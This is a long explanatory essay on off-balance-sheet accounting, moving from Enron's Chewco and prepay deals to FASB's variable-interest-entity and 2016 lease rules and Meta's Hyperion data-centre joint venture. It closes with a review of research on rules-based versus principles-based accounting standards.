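Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, and Enron's managers could not find an outsider to provide it. According to The Independent, Barclays instead made "equity loans" of $11.4 million to two entities that Enron controlled, which then took a stake in Chewco. In November 2001 Enron admitted that its accounting for Chewco and one other partnership had been wrong. The correction added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and $628 million for 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

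Chewco broke the rule because it never had the independent 3 per cent. But the rule required very little. If an independent investor had put up $11.5 million and taken control of Chewco, Enron could lawfully have kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off its balance sheet. Powers and colleagues say the designs of several other deals would also have kept debt off the books if Enron had followed the rules.

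### The unit of account

Enron also borrowed through deals called prepays, which SEC staff used in their 2005 report to illustrate a more general difficulty. A prepay had three parties: Enron, a bank, and a conduit entity that the bank had arranged. With invented figures, it worked like this:

1. The bank pays the conduit $100 million now for oil to be delivered later.
2. The conduit pays Enron $100 million now for oil to be delivered later.
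3. Enron agrees to buy oil from the bank later for $107 million.

Each contract on its own looks like an ordinary commodity trade. Together, they send the oil in a circle from Enron to the conduit, on to the bank and back to Enron, so nobody gains or loses if the oil price changes. Enron receives $100 million now and repays $107 million later, which is a loan. Enron accounted for each contract separately, reporting the cash as coming from its operations and the obligation as a liability from managing price risk, not as debt.

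The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2002) heard from its investigators that Enron had done at least 12 prepays with Chase, worth more than $3.7 billion, and at least 14 with Citigroup, worth more than $4.8 billion. JPMorgan Chase later paid $135 million to settle SEC allegations that it had helped Enron commit fraud. Citigroup paid $120 million over its dealings with Enron and another energy company, Dynegy.

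The right treatment depends on how much accountants count as a single transaction, a problem they call the "unit of account". Synthetic leases raised it too, although they were lawful. The lease, the guarantee, the purchase option and the trust's funding each satisfied the rule that applied to it, but together they amounted to a company borrowing to buy a building. Any rule with a threshold has the same problem, because someone has to decide what to add up before comparing the total with the threshold.

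FASB later addressed a narrow version of the problem, in which a company gives up control of a subsidiary through several separate deals. The rule, which the U.S. Department of Labor reprinted in a 2010 legal brief, lists four signs that the deals may really be one:

- The parties entered into them at the same time or with each other in mind.
- Together they aim at a single commercial result.
- One depends on another going ahead.
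- One makes no economic sense alone but does make sense with the others, such as a sale below the market price followed by a sale above it.

One or more of these signs may be enough, and the company has to consider all the terms and their economic effects.

### Interpretation 46

FASB's main response to Enron was Interpretation 46, issued in January 2003 and revised that December as 46(R). The first of its two steps identifies entities whose votes are a poor guide to who controls them, which FASB called variable interest entities. An entity qualifies if its equity is too small to finance its activities without further support from someone willing to absorb losses. It also qualifies if its equity holders, as a group, lack the power to make the important decisions, are protected from expected losses, or have a cap on their gains.

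FASB also specified what counts as equity. Money does not count if another party to the deal gave or lent it to the investor, or guaranteed the investor's loan. This rule covers arrangements like Chewco's. A practitioner in projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing* says that a promise to put in money later does not count either.

The second step assigns consolidation to whoever absorbs most of the entity's expected losses or, if nobody does, to whoever receives most of its expected gains. Expected losses are, roughly, the amounts by which the entity's assets might fall short of their expected value, weighted by probability. Suppose the $100 million headquarters has a one-in-four chance of ending up worth $120 million, a one-in-four chance of $80 million, and an even chance of $100 million. Ignoring discounting, the expected loss is a quarter of $20 million, or $5 million.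 The company bears all of it through its guarantee and would also receive all of the expected gain, so it has to consolidate the trust despite the outside investor's $3 million.

### What happened to the existing leases

The new rule also covered existing entities, and listed companies had to apply it to special-purpose entities in accounts for periods ending after 15 December 2003. In late 2002 Miller had expected a substantial part of the more than $100 billion of synthetic leases to move onto tenants' balance sheets. Some companies had not waited for the rule; the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme, for example, dropped plans for a synthetic lease in February 2002.

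Much less seems to have moved onto balance sheets than Miller expected, although there are no figures for synthetic leases alone. SEC staff examined the filings of 200 companies, and seven of those companies said the new rule had or would have a material effect. The 200 companies consolidated variable interest entities with $208 billion of assets, about 2 per cent of the companies' total assets. But that figure covers every kind of variable interest entity, and most filings did not make clear whether the new rule was the reason for consolidation.

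Companies had almost a year between the first version and the deadline, and some used it to rewrite their deals. Seven of the 100 largest companies mentioned doing so in their filings, and the staff had heard of many more cases. Some changes transferred real risk or decision-making power, and the staff argued that in those cases the rule had improved reporting even though nothing new appeared on a balance sheet. Other changes were "less substantive". The staff could not tell whether companies were consolidating significantly more special-purpose entities than before, and warned that 46(R) "could well suffer a similar fate" to the lease standard.

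### The 10 per cent presumption

The new rule, 46(R), also has a numerical threshold, under which equity of less than 10 per cent of an entity's assets is presumed to be too little. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the entity has already financed itself without support, that it has as much equity as similar entities that manage without support, or that its equity exceeds its expected losses.

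Equity above 10 per cent is not presumed to be enough, and the company must still work out whether a risky entity needs more. For a synthetic lease, raising the investor's share from $3 million to $10 million would not help, because the guarantee would still protect the investor from expected losses and the purchase option would still cap the gains. The SEC staff published no figures on how much equity entities held after 2003, so their study cannot show whether deals clustered at 10 per cent, but the rule gave companies much less reason to aim for that figure than the 3 per cent test had given them to aim for 3.

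Other parts of 46(R) were easier to structure around. In general, a guarantee on a particular asset counted only if that asset made up more than half of the entity's value. If a landlord owned three equally valuable buildings and leased each to a different company, no tenant's guarantee would meet that threshold. FASB closed part of this gap by treating a building as a separate entity if its loan could be repaid essentially only from that building. Miller had also found that, under the 2002 draft, a bank could own the building through an operating subsidiary instead of a special-purpose entity, which would leave the tenant with only the lease tests to pass.

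Expected losses also depend on forecasts. Two FASB members, George Batavick and Leslie Seidman, voted against 46(R) partly because companies were calculating these losses in different ways. They objected that entities with the same contracts could be treated differently, both in whether the rule applied to them and in who had to consolidate them. FASB's new test measured risk better than the 3 per cent threshold, but it was harder to check because it relied on estimates that companies could dispute.

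In June 2009 FASB changed the second step because of concerns about how 46(R) was being applied, according to the IFRS Foundation. The new test, quoted in Ronen's *Comment*, a letter on bank capital rules, doesn't require calculating a majority. A company consolidates the entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance, and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant. The first step remained, and under FASB (2015) companies still had to determine whether an entity had "sufficient equity at risk".

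## The 2016 lease standards and Meta's Hyperion data centre

Lessees used to be able to keep a lease off the balance sheet if it looked more like a rental than a purchase. The two main accounting boards issued standards in 2016 that ended this. The IASB, whose standards companies in most countries outside the United States follow, issued IFRS 16 in January, and FASB, the US board, issued ASC 842 in February. Listed companies generally began applying them in 2019. Both standards require a lessee to record nearly every lease longer than twelve months as an asset (the right to use the property) and a liability (the present value of the payments it has committed to make).

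Under the 1976 standard, cutting the rent by $193 a year let the manufacturer in the worked lease keep a debt of about $899,000 off its balance sheet. Under either 2016 standard, the same cut only lowers the recorded liability from $900,000 to $899,000, so the manufacturer has no reason to pay an adviser to arrange it.

The two standards differ in how leases affect profit. Under IFRS 16, a lessee treats almost every recorded lease as a financed purchase, so depreciation and interest together exceed the rent in the early years. FASB kept two categories. Finance leases, formerly called capital leases, have the same front-loaded cost, while operating leases have a single cost that is usually level from year to year. US companies also report operating lease liabilities separately from finance lease liabilities, and many lenders do not count the operating ones as debt. A US company can therefore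 still have a reason to prefer an operating lease, though a much weaker one than before.

FASB's 2016 standard replaced the old percentage thresholds with general phrases. A lease is now a finance lease if, for example, it covers the "major part" of the asset's remaining life or the payments amount to "substantially all" of the asset's value. But FASB says in its guidance that one reasonable approach is to read these phrases as 75 per cent and 90 per cent. A company can therefore keep using the old thresholds, and a lease with payments amounting to 89.9 per cent of the asset's value can still be an operating lease. The liability appears on the balance sheet for both finance and operating leases.

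### The lines that remain

Several other choices still affect how much a lessee records:

- A company may leave out leases of twelve months or less. It has to count any renewal it is reasonably certain to take up, so a one-year contract does not always qualify.
- Under IFRS 16 a company may also leave out leases of low-value items such as laptops. The IASB had in mind things worth about $5,000 or less when new. ASC 842 has no such exemption.
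- Rent that depends on sales or use stays out of the liability. Rent tied to an interest rate or price index counts at the level in force when the lease begins, which ends the trick with the prime rate that Dieter described.
- Later years count only if the lessee is "reasonably certain" to renew.
- Under ASC 842, a residual value guarantee counts only to the extent that the lessee will probably have to pay. IFRS 16 refers to the amount the lessee expects to pay.
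- The contract has to be a lease in the first place, which means that the customer controls the use of a particular asset. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) contrasts two payments companies. PayPal includes data centres among its leases, while Block treats the cost of such outside facilities as product development expense.

Only the exemptions for short leases and low-value items set a numerical threshold. Large amounts can depend on the standards' other dividing lines. In the *Leases* note of its 2025 annual report, Meta reported $1.15 billion of "variable lease cost and other", a quarter of its total lease cost, up from $580 million, or 19 per cent, in 2023. The heading covers more than one kind of cost, so the rise does not prove that Meta has been moving rent out of the lease liability.

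The best evidence on how companies responded to ASC 842 is still Li and Venkatachalam's study, which found that listed airlines shifted from operating leases towards ownership. After 1976, heavy lessees had mostly replaced one kind of lease with another, but after 2016 no other kind of long lease would have stayed off the balance sheet. Leasing lets an airline return an aircraft when traffic falls, and the airlines that gave up this right once the accounting changed had probably not valued it very highly. The study covers only one industry, however, and that industry leases unusually heavily.

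### The Hyperion deal

Hyperion is a data centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, for its AI work. Meta started the project alone, then in October 2025 transferred land and unfinished construction to a joint venture. Meta kept 20 per cent of the venture, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 per cent. Meta (2025) announced that the two sides would pay, in proportion to their stakes, about $27 billion for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The Blue Owl funds initially put about $7 billion of cash into the venture, and Meta received about $3 billion from it. A holding company for the funds' stake sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*.

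Meta will lease the whole campus from 2029. Each lease runs for four years, with options to extend it to as many as 20. Meta has also given a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If it leaves and certain other conditions are met, it must make up any shortfall between the property's value at that time and a set threshold. The thresholds add up to about $28 billion and fall over time. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with fuelling a bidding war among lenders.

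Like a synthetic lease, the deal has a short term, a guarantee from the tenant and a landlord set up for the purpose. But the tenant in a synthetic lease kept any gain in the building's value, whereas Meta, with a 20 per cent stake, gives up most of it.

### Four years or twenty

Meta has not yet recorded a liability for the leases, because a lessee does so only when the landlord makes the property available. In its first-quarter report, Meta (2026) valued its stake in the venture at $2.37 billion and its initial lease commitment at $12.31 billion, or about $3.08 billion a year for four years.

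To compare a four-year term with a twenty-year one, suppose that the rent never changes, that Meta pays at the end of each year, and that the discount rate is 4.3 per cent, the average for Meta's operating leases at the end of 2025. For a term of n years,

liability (in $ billion) = 3.08 × (1 − 1.043^−n) / 0.043.

| Meta's judgement in 2029 | Lease liability recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Renewal not reasonably certain, no guarantee payment probable | $11.1 billion |
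| Renewal not reasonably certain, guarantee payment of $8 billion after four years probable | $17.9 billion |
| All renewals up to 20 years reasonably certain | $40.7 billion |

A higher discount rate narrows the gap, but at 6.5 per cent the liability would still be $10.5 billion for a four-year lease term and $33.9 billion for a twenty-year term.

The new US standard is more lenient than the old one in its treatment of guarantees. Under the 1976 standard, a lessee had to count its whole guarantee, however unlikely it was to pay. If the thresholds still totalled $28 billion after four years, the rent and guarantee together would have a present value of $34.8 billion. Hyperion's leases would have been capital leases unless the campus was worth more than about $38.6 billion, and Meta would have had to record the lower of $34.8 billion and the value of the campus. The true present value would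 be less than $34.8 billion because the thresholds fall. Under ASC 842, a company still counts the whole guarantee when it decides whether a lease is an operating or a finance lease. But even if Hyperion's leases were finance leases, the liability for a four-year term would remain $11.1 billion.

### Who controls the venture

Meta also had to decide whether to put the venture itself on its balance sheet. The venture is a variable interest entity, so under FASB's 2009 test Meta must consolidate it if Meta has both power over its main activities and significant exposure to its losses or gains.

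Meta could clearly bear significant losses. It puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, made up of the $28 billion guarantee threshold, $12.31 billion of rent, its $2.37 billion stake and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion of further funding. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but it means the accounting depends on who has the power.

Meta concluded that it does not have the power to direct the decisions that most affect the venture. It identified these as decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta does manage the construction and the property, and its leases cover the whole campus.

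Jonathan Weil, who reported on Union Pacific's headquarters in 2004, criticised Meta's accounting in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025. He wrote that the outcome "looks too good to be true, and it probably is", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'*. According to *Beyond the hype*, by deepquarry and McKenna, part of his case is that Meta is treating a campus built for its own specialised needs as one other tenants could readily use.

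If Meta stays for 20 years, the venture won't need another tenant, and its results will depend largely on whether construction stays within budget and the campus runs well. Meta manages both construction and operations. In Meta's favour, a contract governs the rent while Meta stays, so much of the investors' financial uncertainty is about what the campus will be worth if Meta leaves. Neither reading is absurd, and FASB's test has no numerical threshold that would decide between them.

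Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the company's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for material items that require especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement from the auditor. EY said it did so because it was hard to decide which activities most affect the venture and whether Meta directs them. McKenna and deepquarry point out that auditors use the label for hard questions and that it doesn't indicate whether the accounting is aggressive, though some commentators took it as a warning.

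### Likely, but not reasonably certain

The judgements about renewal and the guarantee determine which row of the table applies. According to the rating agency Moody's, quoted in Fortune (2026), a company that thinks it will likely renew, but is not reasonably certain to, can keep both the later rent and the guarantee out of its liabilities.

Suppose that in 2029 Meta sees a 70 per cent chance that it will renew after four years, and a 40 per cent chance that the campus will be worth less than the threshold if it leaves. Renewal is likely but arguably not reasonably certain, so the later rent does not count. The chance of a guarantee payment is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, which is not probable, so the guarantee does not count either. Yet Meta will certainly either renew and pay more rent, or leave and be bound by its guarantee of the campus's value.

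Meta's assumptions are consistent on these figures, although critics have called them contradictory, according to Longport's summary of the dispute. The 40 per cent may be too low, because Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing had collapsed, when the campus would be worth least. Even so, the chance of a payment could not exceed the 30 per cent chance that Meta leaves. The problem is in the standard, which treats each uncertain payment as all or nothing, so two substantial possibilities can both count as zero.

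FASB attached no percentage to "reasonably certain". A lessee has to weigh its economic incentives, including the cost of moving, its spending on improvements and the importance of the property to its business. All of these seem to favour renewal at Hyperion, which Meta will presumably fill with its own servers. Still, an auditor who puts the chance of renewal at 90 per cent would struggle to prove that a company's estimate of 70 per cent is wrong. Under the 1976 standard, advisers adjusted the rent until the calculation gave 89.9 per cent, just below the 90 per cent threshold. Without that threshold, the accounting for a deal like Hyperion depends on a defensible opinion about what the tenant will do years later.

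### Meta's case for short leases

Meta says it chose the four-year term for flexibility as AI markets and technology develop. Moody's offers some support for this. US data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI chips and related equipment typically last only four to six. Technology companies therefore now ask for shorter terms with options to renew, and landlords want a guarantee in return.

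The life of the chips explains only part of this. The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived equipment, and a tenant can install new chips in an old building. But a later generation of chips might need more power or cooling than the building can supply, or Meta might need less computing than it expects. An option to leave is valuable in those cases, but the guarantee makes it less valuable because Meta might have to pay billions of dollars to leave.

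The cost of the guarantee is also in dispute. According to IFR, a capital markets publication, the rating agency S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. If that appraisal proves right, Meta can leave without paying anything. But the campus is unfinished, and its value in 2033 will depend on demand from other companies for a very large data centre in rural Louisiana.

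No public evidence shows what Meta would have done under different accounting rules. Meta moved a project it had already started into a new venture, and a late change like that can suggest structuring. But the move also brought in outside money and passed most of the possible gains to someone else, so it had purposes beyond the accounting.

### Leases signed but not yet begun

Hyperion is a small part of the leases that companies have signed but not yet recorded. Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion of future lease payments at the largest US cloud and technology companies at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier and equal to 113 per cent of the companies' debt as Moody's measures it. According to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), the total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had reached about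 $1.3 trillion by November 2026.

Meta's own total for payments on future leases was $103.77 billion at the end of 2025 and $182.88 billion three months later. It had $25.15 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet at the end of 2025. The two measures are not directly comparable, because companies discount recorded liabilities to present value but report payments on future leases at face value.

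Most of this is due to timing, not structuring. A tenant generally pays no rent on a building the landlord has not handed over, and a liability will appear when each lease begins. But that liability will cover only the years and payments that the company judges certain or probable enough. If Hyperion is typical, the footnote totals already leave out the renewals and the guarantee.

### The official response

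At an accounting conference in December 2025, Ella Karafiat of the SEC staff said that data centre deals could require careful evaluation of who holds the power and who bears the gains and losses. In January 2026 four Democratic senators asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators led by the Treasury secretary, to examine AI-related debt. Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt* reports that one of the senators, Elizabeth Warren, argued that arrangements like Meta's make a company look less indebted than it is and so let it borrow more.

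In April, FASB opened a research project on data centres and their financing. Its staff will report to the board, which will then decide whether to consider new rules. FASB had given no timetable, according to CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026). In May, York, an SEC accounting official, called for clearer disclosure so that investors can see how the parts of a single transaction fit together. She also invited companies to bring questions to the staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*. Better disclosure would help with the unit-of-account problem that Enron's prepays exposed, but it would not change what goes on the balance sheet.

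Meta used the structure again that summer. In July Meta (2026) announced a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, owned 80 per cent by funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock and 20 per cent by Meta. The leases run for four years with four options to extend, and Meta's guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion.

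## What accounting research found about rules and principles

In 2029 Meta will have to judge whether it is "reasonably certain" to stay at Hyperion, a phrase FASB did not define with a number. Standards that rely on such phrases gained official support after Enron collapsed, when critics complained that a company could pass every technical test in US accounting and still mislead its investors. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the SEC's staff to study a move to principles-based standards, which state an objective and leave its application to judgement. The SEC released the study in July 2003.

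### What the SEC staff proposed

The SEC staff thought bright lines gave companies a "roadmap" for avoiding a standard's purpose. One of their main examples was the old accounting for mergers. A company that took over another by exchanging shares could record the target's assets either at the price it had paid (the purchase method) or at the values already in the target's books (the pooling method).

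Suppose a company pays $1,000 in shares for a target with a book value of $400 and yearly profits of $300. If the extra $600 relates to assets that will last six years, the purchase method adds $100 a year of depreciation and cuts the target's reported profit to $200. Under pooling, the profit stays at $300, even though the cash flows are the same under both methods.

To qualify for pooling, a deal had to meet 12 criteria, almost all of them bright lines. For example, the buyer had to acquire at least 90 per cent of the target. Issuing a single restricted share to an employee at the wrong time could disqualify the deal. Companies paid advisers to help them meet the criteria and asked for rulings on doubtful cases, and each ruling made the rules longer. The lease rules had grown in the same way. By 2003 they consisted of 16 FASB statements and interpretations, nine technical bulletins and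 more than 30 issues considered by the Emerging Issues Task Force.

The staff recommended what they called objectives-oriented standards. Each standard would state its objective, follow from a consistent set of concepts, have few exceptions, avoid percentage tests, and include enough guidance for companies to apply it consistently.

The guidance distinguishes this proposal from "principles-only" standards, which the staff rejected. US companies once had to record a loss when a long-lived asset was impaired, but no standard explained how to decide whether it was. Two companies with the same ageing factory could reach different answers, and a regulator would struggle to prove either one wrong. The staff thought a well-written objectives-oriented standard might need less judgement than either principles-only standards or detailed rules. Even under detailed rules, accountants had to use judgement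 to work out which exception applied.

The SEC staff's model of a principles-based standard was the one FASB had adopted to replace the old merger rules. It's a good standard, but it is odd evidence for principles. FASB abolished pooling instead of replacing the 12 criteria with a general description of it, so companies had nothing to gain by qualifying. The 2016 lease standards have a similar effect, because they put both kinds of lease on the balance sheet. In their 2005 report, the SEC staff traced the clustering of leases to the "all or nothing" treatment on either side of the line. Most of the research is about a different remedy, making the line vague while keeping the all-or-nothing treatment.

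The staff also acknowledged that nobody could test their proposal directly before FASB adopted it. Their study is a policy argument informed by how companies had used the old rules.

### The case for detailed rules

Katherine Schipper, then a FASB member, called the US system only "allegedly" rules-based in *Principles-based accounting standards* (2003). She argued that its standards already rested on recognisable principles, to which FASB had added detail. Detail can help two companies report the same transaction in the same way, and it gives an auditor something to check.

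Companies and auditors also ask for detail. The Emerging Issues Task Force had considered 434 questions since 1984, about 24 a year. The SEC staff wanted it to turn more questions away, but they accepted that someone else would answer them, perhaps the large accounting firms or trade groups. The staff also said that much of the comparability attributed to fixed rules is illusory, because two nearly identical leases on either side of the 90 per cent threshold get opposite treatments. That criticism is fair for leases near the threshold, but a fixed test does produce consistent answers for leases further from it.

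Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, reviewed experiments and surveys on how accountants behave under each kind of standard. He separated two functions of a standard, which are to communicate what companies should do and to constrain those that would rather do something else.

People interpret vague words differently. US companies, for example, had to record a loss from a lawsuit if the loss was "probable" and they could estimate it. When Amer and colleagues asked experienced audit managers in the 1990s to express such words as numerical probabilities, the answers varied widely. The managers also interpreted "probable" differently depending on the context, in ways that FASB's members had not intended.

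A number does not always solve this problem, because someone still has to estimate the thing it measures. Studies comparing auditors' numerical and verbal risk ratings had mixed results on which produced more consensus. Fixed tests suit leases better than lawsuits, because a lease contract sets out most of the payments. But a long list of rules can confuse people. When faced with a lot of complexity, they tend to ignore some of the information and combine the rest crudely.

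Nelson's discussion of constraint included experiments he had run with Cuccia and Hackenbrack (1995). Professional tax preparers had to decide how aggressively to report a client's position, some under a vague verbal standard and others under a stricter numerical one. Preparers with the verbal standard interpreted its wording generously, while those with the numerical standard interpreted the evidence generously and made equally aggressive decisions. Retailers had done much the same with the 75 per cent lease test when they assumed that shops would last 75 years.

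### What auditors let through

The best data on attempts to get around real standards come from *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002). In this survey, 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms described 515 attempts by clients to manage earnings, meaning to steer the profit they reported.

The researchers classed a standard as precise if it contained a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or banned the treatment in question. They classed an attempt as structured if the client changed the timing or nature of a contract or activity. In the other attempts, the client relied on a judgement or an estimate. This table is calculated from counts in Nelson's review.

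| Standard and type of attempt | Attempts | Auditor required a correction | Auditor let it stand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise, structured | 46 | 7 (15%) | 39 |
| Precise, not structured | 156 | 97 (62%) | 59 |
| Imprecise, structured | 21 | 7 (33%) | 14 |
| Imprecise, not structured | 292 | 115 (39%) | 177 |

Structuring usually succeeded when the standard was precise. Auditors were reluctant to argue that a deal's substance should override its form once the client had clearly met the stated criteria, even if the standard included a warning that the criteria did not apply in every case. Clients who hadn't structured a deal around a precise rule usually had to correct their accounts, often because they hadn't known about the rule. Structuring was also more common where it was more likely to succeed, accounting for 23 per cent of the attempts under precise standards and 7 per cent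 of those under imprecise ones.

Critics of the SEC staff can cite the same table. Auditors corrected 51 per cent of all attempts under precise standards and 39 per cent under imprecise ones. They accepted 177 unstructured attempts under imprecise standards, more than four times the number of structured attempts they accepted under precise ones. When asked why, auditors often said that the matter was subjective and they could not prove the client wrong.

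These figures come from auditors' memories, so they include only attempts the auditors noticed. Auditors may not have recognized a carefully structured lease as an attempt to manage earnings. The survey also leaves out attempts that a standard deterred, so it does not settle which kind of standard restrains companies more overall. It still shows that removing the percentages would not have affected the larger group of successful attempts.

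### Finance chiefs and auditors under vague standards

Executives may be more careful than auditors when a standard is vague. In two experiments, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to classify a lease. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. They also agreed with one another more, which is evidence against the concern that principles must make accounts less comparable.

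Most of the experiments on auditors in Nelson's review, however, suggest that auditors are more willing to accept a client's preferred treatment when the standard leaves room for argument. Trompeter (1994), for instance, gave audit partners one case in which a standard clearly ruled out the client's preferred treatment and two in which the treatment was wrong but arguable. The partners were more willing to let the client report higher income in the arguable cases.

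Both results make sense if people avoid positions they may have to defend. An auditor who refuses a client's treatment needs grounds for refusing, and a vague standard provides weak ones. A finance chief who proposes an aggressive treatment may have to justify it later to a regulator or a court. That would have been easy under SFAS 13 for a lease at 89.9 per cent, but it is harder under a vague standard, which has no threshold to point to.

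Incentives affect how people apply both vague and precise standards. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) found that auditors interpreted the same vague requirement more conservatively when the client exposed them to a greater risk of lawsuits and lost reputation. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* describes another experiment, in which people with short-term incentives made more income-raising choices under precise standards than under vague ones, while those with long-term incentives reported less current income under the precise standards. Precision seems to have made it easier for people to shift profit in whichever direction suited them.

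### Leases outside the laboratory

In an experiment, a finance chief classifies a lease that someone else has written. A real company can also rewrite the lease, take advice and find out what its auditor will accept. Published accounts are therefore better evidence of what happens when a standard-setter removes numerical thresholds.

*How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), an overview by the consultancy Brattle, reports that research on leases generally found less aggressive reporting under more principles-based standards, perhaps because companies feared lawsuits. But *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) found almost no such benefit among retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study covered a period in which Australia and the United Kingdom switched from national to international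 standards, and one of its tests also used Canada's switch.

Companies did not treat materially more of their leases as capital leases under the standards that explicitly required them to apply a principle, or under those that had no bright-line tests. One possible reason is that accountants kept using the familiar percentages as a rule of thumb, which FASB now openly permits. Another is that most of the leases were rentals on any sensible reading. If the first explanation is right, removing a numerical threshold from a standard has little effect once accountants are used to applying it.

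### Lawsuits

Companies often object to principles because a court may second-guess their judgement years later. The SEC staff thought this fear was sometimes overstated and companies could protect themselves by recording their reasons when they made a decision. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler later tested whether the type of standard affects the risk of a lawsuit.

The University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* (2013) describes an analysis of 353 class actions that investors brought between 1996 and 2005. The company had restated its earnings in 189 of these cases and had not in the other 164. CFO reports that the researchers also looked at 84 restatements that did not lead to a lawsuit. They scored the standards in each case from zero to four, based on bright lines, exceptions, implementation guidance and general detail. Lease accounting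 scored four, and accounting for uncertain losses scored zero.

Companies that had broken a more rules-based standard were less likely to face a lawsuit. The researchers attribute this to the fact that shareholders have to prove intent, and a manager who has broken a complicated rule can plausibly call it an innocent mistake. In cases without a restatement, shareholders had only public information and could not point to a specific broken rule, so they tended to allege breaches of principles. Once a case was under way, the type of standard had no detectable relation to its outcome.

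The study supports companies' belief that principles bring more legal risk than rules. But that risk may also be why finance chiefs are cautious, so a reform that protected them from it could remove much of the benefit of principles. The study also covers only alleged breaches, and a company that wrote a lease at 89.9 per cent had broken no rule. Shareholders would have found it even harder to sue that company over the classification.

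The researchers could not observe claims that lawyers dropped before filing or tell whether a principles-based system would produce fewer restatements. McInnis doubted that such a system would stay principles-based for long, because companies would keep asking for exceptions and guidance.

### How standard-setters and companies adapt to each other

Most of this research compares one fixed standard with another. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, modelled what happens when standard setters and companies respond to each other. In his model, an accounting report has two possible classifications, and the official standard sets the requirements for the one companies prefer. Because companies can spend money to meet those requirements artificially, the line they follow in practice, which Dye called the shadow standard, differs from the official one.

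A lease with invented figures shows how the gap arises. Suppose operating treatment is worth $100,000 to a company, and each percentage point by which it lowers the present value of its payments costs $20,000 in fees and concessions. It will pay to move a lease by up to five points:

maximum shift = value of the preferred treatment / cost per point = 100,000 / 20,000 = 5.

If the official line is 90 per cent, companies can get operating treatment for leases that would otherwise have come to as much as 95 per cent, so the shadow standard is 95. A standard-setter who wants a line of 90 in practice has to set the official one at 85. But companies with leases between 85 and 90 per cent then have to pay for restructuring to get the operating treatment the standard-setter meant them to have. For a lease at 88 per cent, this costs about $60,000.

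If advisers halve the cost of structuring by reusing their documents, companies can shift a lease by ten points. The shadow standard then moves back to 95, and the standard-setter has to lower the official line to 80. Dye analysed when this kind of standards creep occurs and introduced the idea of a Nash accounting standard, named after the equilibrium in game theory in which each side's choice is its best response to the other's. Structuring can continue at such an equilibrium, but the standard-setter has allowed for it.

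In practice standard-setters also respond slowly. *Financial Engineering and the Arms Race Between Accounting Standard Setters and Preparers* (Dye, Glover and Sunder, 2015) used the history of lease accounting to show that companies can move faster than the boards that regulate them. Sunder wrote in *Financial Reporting and Financial Engineering* that financial engineers may need less than three hours to get around a standard that took three years to write. FASB's answers to such schemes don't always help it catch up. Sunder (2011) pointed out in *Paradox of Writing Clear Rules* that each clarification also shows companies more clearly what remains open.

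Dye and colleagues also proved that no way of writing accounting standards, whether as rules or as principles, can eliminate all financial engineering. They suggested judging a standard partly by how much effort companies will put into getting around it. This test favours standards under which a small change in the contract causes only a small change in the accounts.

They also warned about standards that are difficult to audit. They believed that FASB and its international counterpart had written their statements of basic concepts as if managers shared the boards' wish for informative accounts, and that this may partly explain why auditors struggle to check reports prepared under some recent standards.

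### The institutions that principles need

The SEC staff wrote that objectives-oriented standards would have smaller benefits and higher costs without the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditors' independence, created a new body to inspect their work and gave more power to audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor). They also cited the view that Britain's principles-based system did not succeed until the country added effective enforcement.

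Auditors' independence matters more when a standard relies on their judgement. Nelson described an experiment in which Beeler and Hunton asked audit partners whether a client was likely to stay in business. The partners took a more favourable view of the evidence when they needed to keep the client, because they had underpriced the first audit or hoped to sell it other services. But principles may also make auditors more diligent. *The Impact of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards on Auditors' Motivations* (Peytcheva, Wright and Majoor, 2014) found that auditors wanted more evidence under principles-based standards because they felt more accountable for how they reached their conclusions.

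The evidence on audit committees is mixed. In Agoglia and colleagues' experiments, a strong committee made finance chiefs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one. Auditors, however, seem to need the committee's support more when guidance is lacking. Ng and Tan found that auditors were more likely to accept a client's aggressive treatment when there was no authoritative guidance and the committee was weak. But committees may be least helpful in those cases. In an experiment by Knapp (1987), committee members were less likely to back the auditor against management when the rule called for judgement.

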